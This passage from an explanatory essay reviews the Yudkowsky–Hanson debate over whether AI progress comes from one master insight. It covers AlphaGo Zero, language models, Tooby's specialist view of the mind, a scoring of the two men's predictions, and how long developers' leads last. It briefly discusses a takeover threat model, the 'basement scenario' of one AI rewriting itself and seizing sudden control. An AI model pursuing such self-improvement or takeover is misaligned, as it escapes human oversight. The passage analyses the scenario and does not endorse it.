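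Yudkowsky's best example on the other side is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Within days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. Hanson replied that this was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content. The success has also been hard to repeat in messier settings. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II started by imitating human players, because random play almost never led to anything worth learning from.

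Language models acquire their content in a way much less like what Hanson expected. He admired Cyc, a project in which people have spent decades entering facts about the world by hand as logical statements. A language model picks up far more by predicting the next word, without anyone having to decide how to represent each fact. Gradient descent on a large network comes close to the trick for acquiring content that Yudkowsky had in mind, provided that people have already written the content down.

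That condition matters because science was supposed to be a trick for discovering new things, not for absorbing what others had found. Models that learn only from text learn what people have already discovered, so their breadth is weaker evidence for such a trick than the proof in number theory. In that proof, the agents started from what mathematicians had written but produced something no text contained.

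### A bundle of specialists or a general learner?

Some researchers deny that any master algorithm exists. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) argues that a program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, thought evolution had built human intelligence by combining many "idiot savants", each good at one job, such as judging distances, reading faces or avoiding infection. In his view, general intelligence would come from adding more specialists and working out which to trust in each situation, not from adding more neurons or transistors.

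Hanson made a similar point in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019). He thought most of the value in any set of tools lies in the more specific ones, and he saw no reason to expect intelligence to be different.

The no-free-lunch theorems support Tooby only if all possible problems are equally likely. His stronger argument is that natural selection favored programs that solved particular problems, rather than a method for solving every problem. This is a plausible account of how brains evolved, but engineers have since trained a single network on one task, and it learned to translate, write programs and explain jokes without a separate program for each.

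Tooby may still be right about what is inside a trained network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each word, much like his arrangement of specialists. But gradient descent trains both the sub-networks and the router, and engineers do not assign each sub-network a subject. A general method can produce specialists, so finding specialists in a mind does not show that it developed piece by piece.

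Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue the opposite in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* argues that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers, but a variant of the method that mastered Go also broke records in chess, and developers extended it to Atari video games. People have built moon rockets despite having no instincts for building them.

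The supplement illustrates this with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could help plan another town. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the test of generality is how much something can learn, not how much it knows. They admit that nobody has a good formal theory of the difference.

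Language models do less well on that test than their range of knowledge suggests. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train large models on more than ten trillion. But a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. It learned to do this during training, much as Beth learned to use maps.

### How the debaters' predictions turned out

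The 2023 review that put Hanson slightly ahead found some of the predictions much easier to judge than the dispute about insights. The table lists the clearest of these predictions.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Had almost no chance of working | Was a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI or brain emulations first | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
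| Sharing between AI systems | Hard, because designs would differ | Easy, because designs would converge | Hanson |
| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | A major source of progress | Hanson |

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Companies have instead had to fill data centres with specialised chips. He can still argue that a better algorithm would need far less computing power, but anyone who relied on his view would have been surprised by how much of it developers have used since AlexNet.

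In a comment, Paul Christiano disagreed with some of the scoring. He sided with Yudkowsky on whether AI systems would share learned content, because developers mostly retrain their models from scratch. He thought the importance of human content favoured Hanson, since the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people. He considered it clear only that Yudkowsky had been right to expect very general architectures and to expect AI fairly soon, and that Hanson had been right about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

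In a discussion published in 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He also conceded that capabilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, which he had told Hanson would be needed for fast gains. This concession matters because the basement scenario relied on an AI that rewrites itself. The success of simple architectures is also hard to count in his favour, since the 2023 review found no clear prediction of it in the debate.

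AI systems have since begun a weaker form of self-improvement by helping with research on their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability has been raising the productivity of AI research by about 9%. In its model, progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. The paper describes the estimate as rough and notes that the effect has been getting stronger.

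Hanson has changed his mind less. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, that the current boom looked like earlier ones, and that AlphaGo was a larger step than usual but in line with the previous seventy years of computing. Part of his evidence for small steps was that in every field most papers get only a few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small part of the total. But citations measure attention, and a widely used method may improve performance far more than its share of citations suggests. In a 2023 essay for *Quillette*, Hanson still thought that a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI would require a string of unlikely assumptions. That position has held up much better than his forecast of a century, which now looks far too long.

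### Who holds the trick?

The Transformer is the best test so far of whether one group can keep a master trick in AI to itself, though its inventors did not try to. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in June 2017. OpenAI used it a year later for its first GPT model, and in 2022 released the chatbot that made the technology famous.

A group would struggle to keep such a method secret if its value depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method of this kind may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a small team with little computing power could find it without realising its value. A company with huge data centres would see that value much sooner, but so would its rivals as their own training runs grew. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that nobody with enough computing power could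 have missed the advantage for long.

Current gaps between developers are short. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to calculate how far downloadable models were behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The true lead may be longer, because these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

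Whether a short lead matters depends on what people measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions right, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending keeps growing. The proof assumes that both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last forever. A model that is right 99% of the time scores almost as well on a test as one that is right 99.9% of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes, which could keep it from finishing a job with hundreds of steps.

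Byrnes expects rivals to find it harder to catch up after the next large idea than they did after the Transformer. He reads the history of language models as evidence that people get close to the best a method can do soon after they start using it, which would leave rivals little time to respond. He also expects the next kind of AI to need little computing power and no collection of human text. If he is right, the largest data centre would be much less of an advantage, and a small team could make a lot of progress before anyone noticed. But language models, the most general systems so far, have depended on huge amounts of computing power and text.
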